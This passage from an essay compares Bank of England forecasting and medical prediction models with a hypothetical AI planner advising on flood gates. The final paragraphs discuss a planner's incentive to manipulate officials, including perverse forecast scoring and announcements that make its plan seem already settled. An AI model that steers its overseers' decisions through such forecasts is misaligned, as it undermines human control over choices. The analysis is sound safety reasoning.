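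That 6.2 percent figure was based on the interest rates that markets expected at the time. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* quotes the Bank as saying this outcome was "likely to warrant a forceful tightening in monetary policy". If oil prices had followed that scenario, the Bank would have raised rates further than in the scenario, and inflation would probably have come down sooner. The figure showed how serious the danger was without predicting how much inflation the Bank would allow.

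By July, the Bank of England had brought back its central forecast, alongside scenarios. The forecast assumed that rates would reach around 4.25 percent, as markets expected, and showed inflation peaking at 2.9 percent and eventually falling below the 2 percent target. From this, an analyst named Dales inferred in LiveSquawk's *BoE holds rates as hawks gain another member* that the Bank thought rates should end up lower than markets expected, or not rise from 3.75 percent at all. When a forecast assumes the rates that markets expect, readers still have to work out the Bank's intentions from the gap between forecast inflation and the target.

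The Bank has made more progress in checking old forecasts. In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech, Taylor presents an analysis of why the Bank's August 2021 forecast missed the peak of inflation in late 2022. Staff ran the actual paths of interest rates, energy prices, exchange rates and government budgets through the models behind the original forecast. This separates the error caused by wrong assumptions from the error that remains when the assumptions are right.

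Separating the model's error from the effect of a policy change can alter how accurate a forecast looks. Suppose the bank in the table forecasts 2.5 percent inflation on the market path, then raises its rate to 5.75 percent, and inflation turns out to be 2.6 percent. The forecast seems to have missed by only 0.1 points, but the bank's model would have forecast 2.0 percent at the higher rate. The model's error was therefore 0.6 points, most of which the rate increase offset. A town could run the same check after a storm by entering the actual gate settings into the planner's model.

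### How far the cases carry over to an AI planner

Hospitals have much better feedback than central banks. If using a model cuts six-month survival from 60 to 50 percent, as in the radiotherapy example, a trial with nearly 400 patients in each half would usually detect it. The trial would need somewhat more patients if those who share a doctor have similar outcomes. A central bank has one economy and can't give half of it a different interest rate. The river town is in the same position, with only a few severe storms each decade. A planner that helps with thousands of similar software repairs or insurance claims is more like a hospital. Its operators could withhold its forecasts from a random share of teams and compare the results.

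Speed can cancel that advantage. Doctors explained the asthma rule at a project meeting before any patient was at risk, but a planner may work faster than people can hold such meetings. If it advises on 100 cases a day and each result takes six months to arrive, it will have advised on about 18,000 cases before anyone can check the first. Central banks move slowly enough to discuss each forecast at length, but they still relied for years on assumptions that they later abandoned.

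The pneumonia and radiotherapy models also differ from a planner in their incentives. They were trained on old records, and no reward depended on what happened next, so they had no incentive to influence doctors. They were dangerous because they predicted outcomes under usual care, and the people using them were about to change that care. Removing a planner's incentive to manipulate, as Bengio and colleagues propose, therefore wouldn't be enough. The planner would also have to predict what would happen if somebody carried out the plan and what would happen if nobody did, as their design is meant to do.

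Central bankers have a stake in the outcome, but their job is to control inflation, so they are glad when their action keeps an alarming forecast from coming true. If their pay depended on the accuracy of the unchanged-rate forecast, they would earn most by leaving the rate alone. A planner would face the same incentive if its developers took its forecast of what would happen without the plan and scored it against what happened in storms when officials had opened the gates.

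A central bank decides the policy it forecasts, so people learn something about its intentions when it publishes its own policy path. An AI planner that only advises has no such authority, so if it announces that officials will probably adopt its plan, it is guessing about other people's decisions. Officials who read the guess may feel that the matter is already settled.
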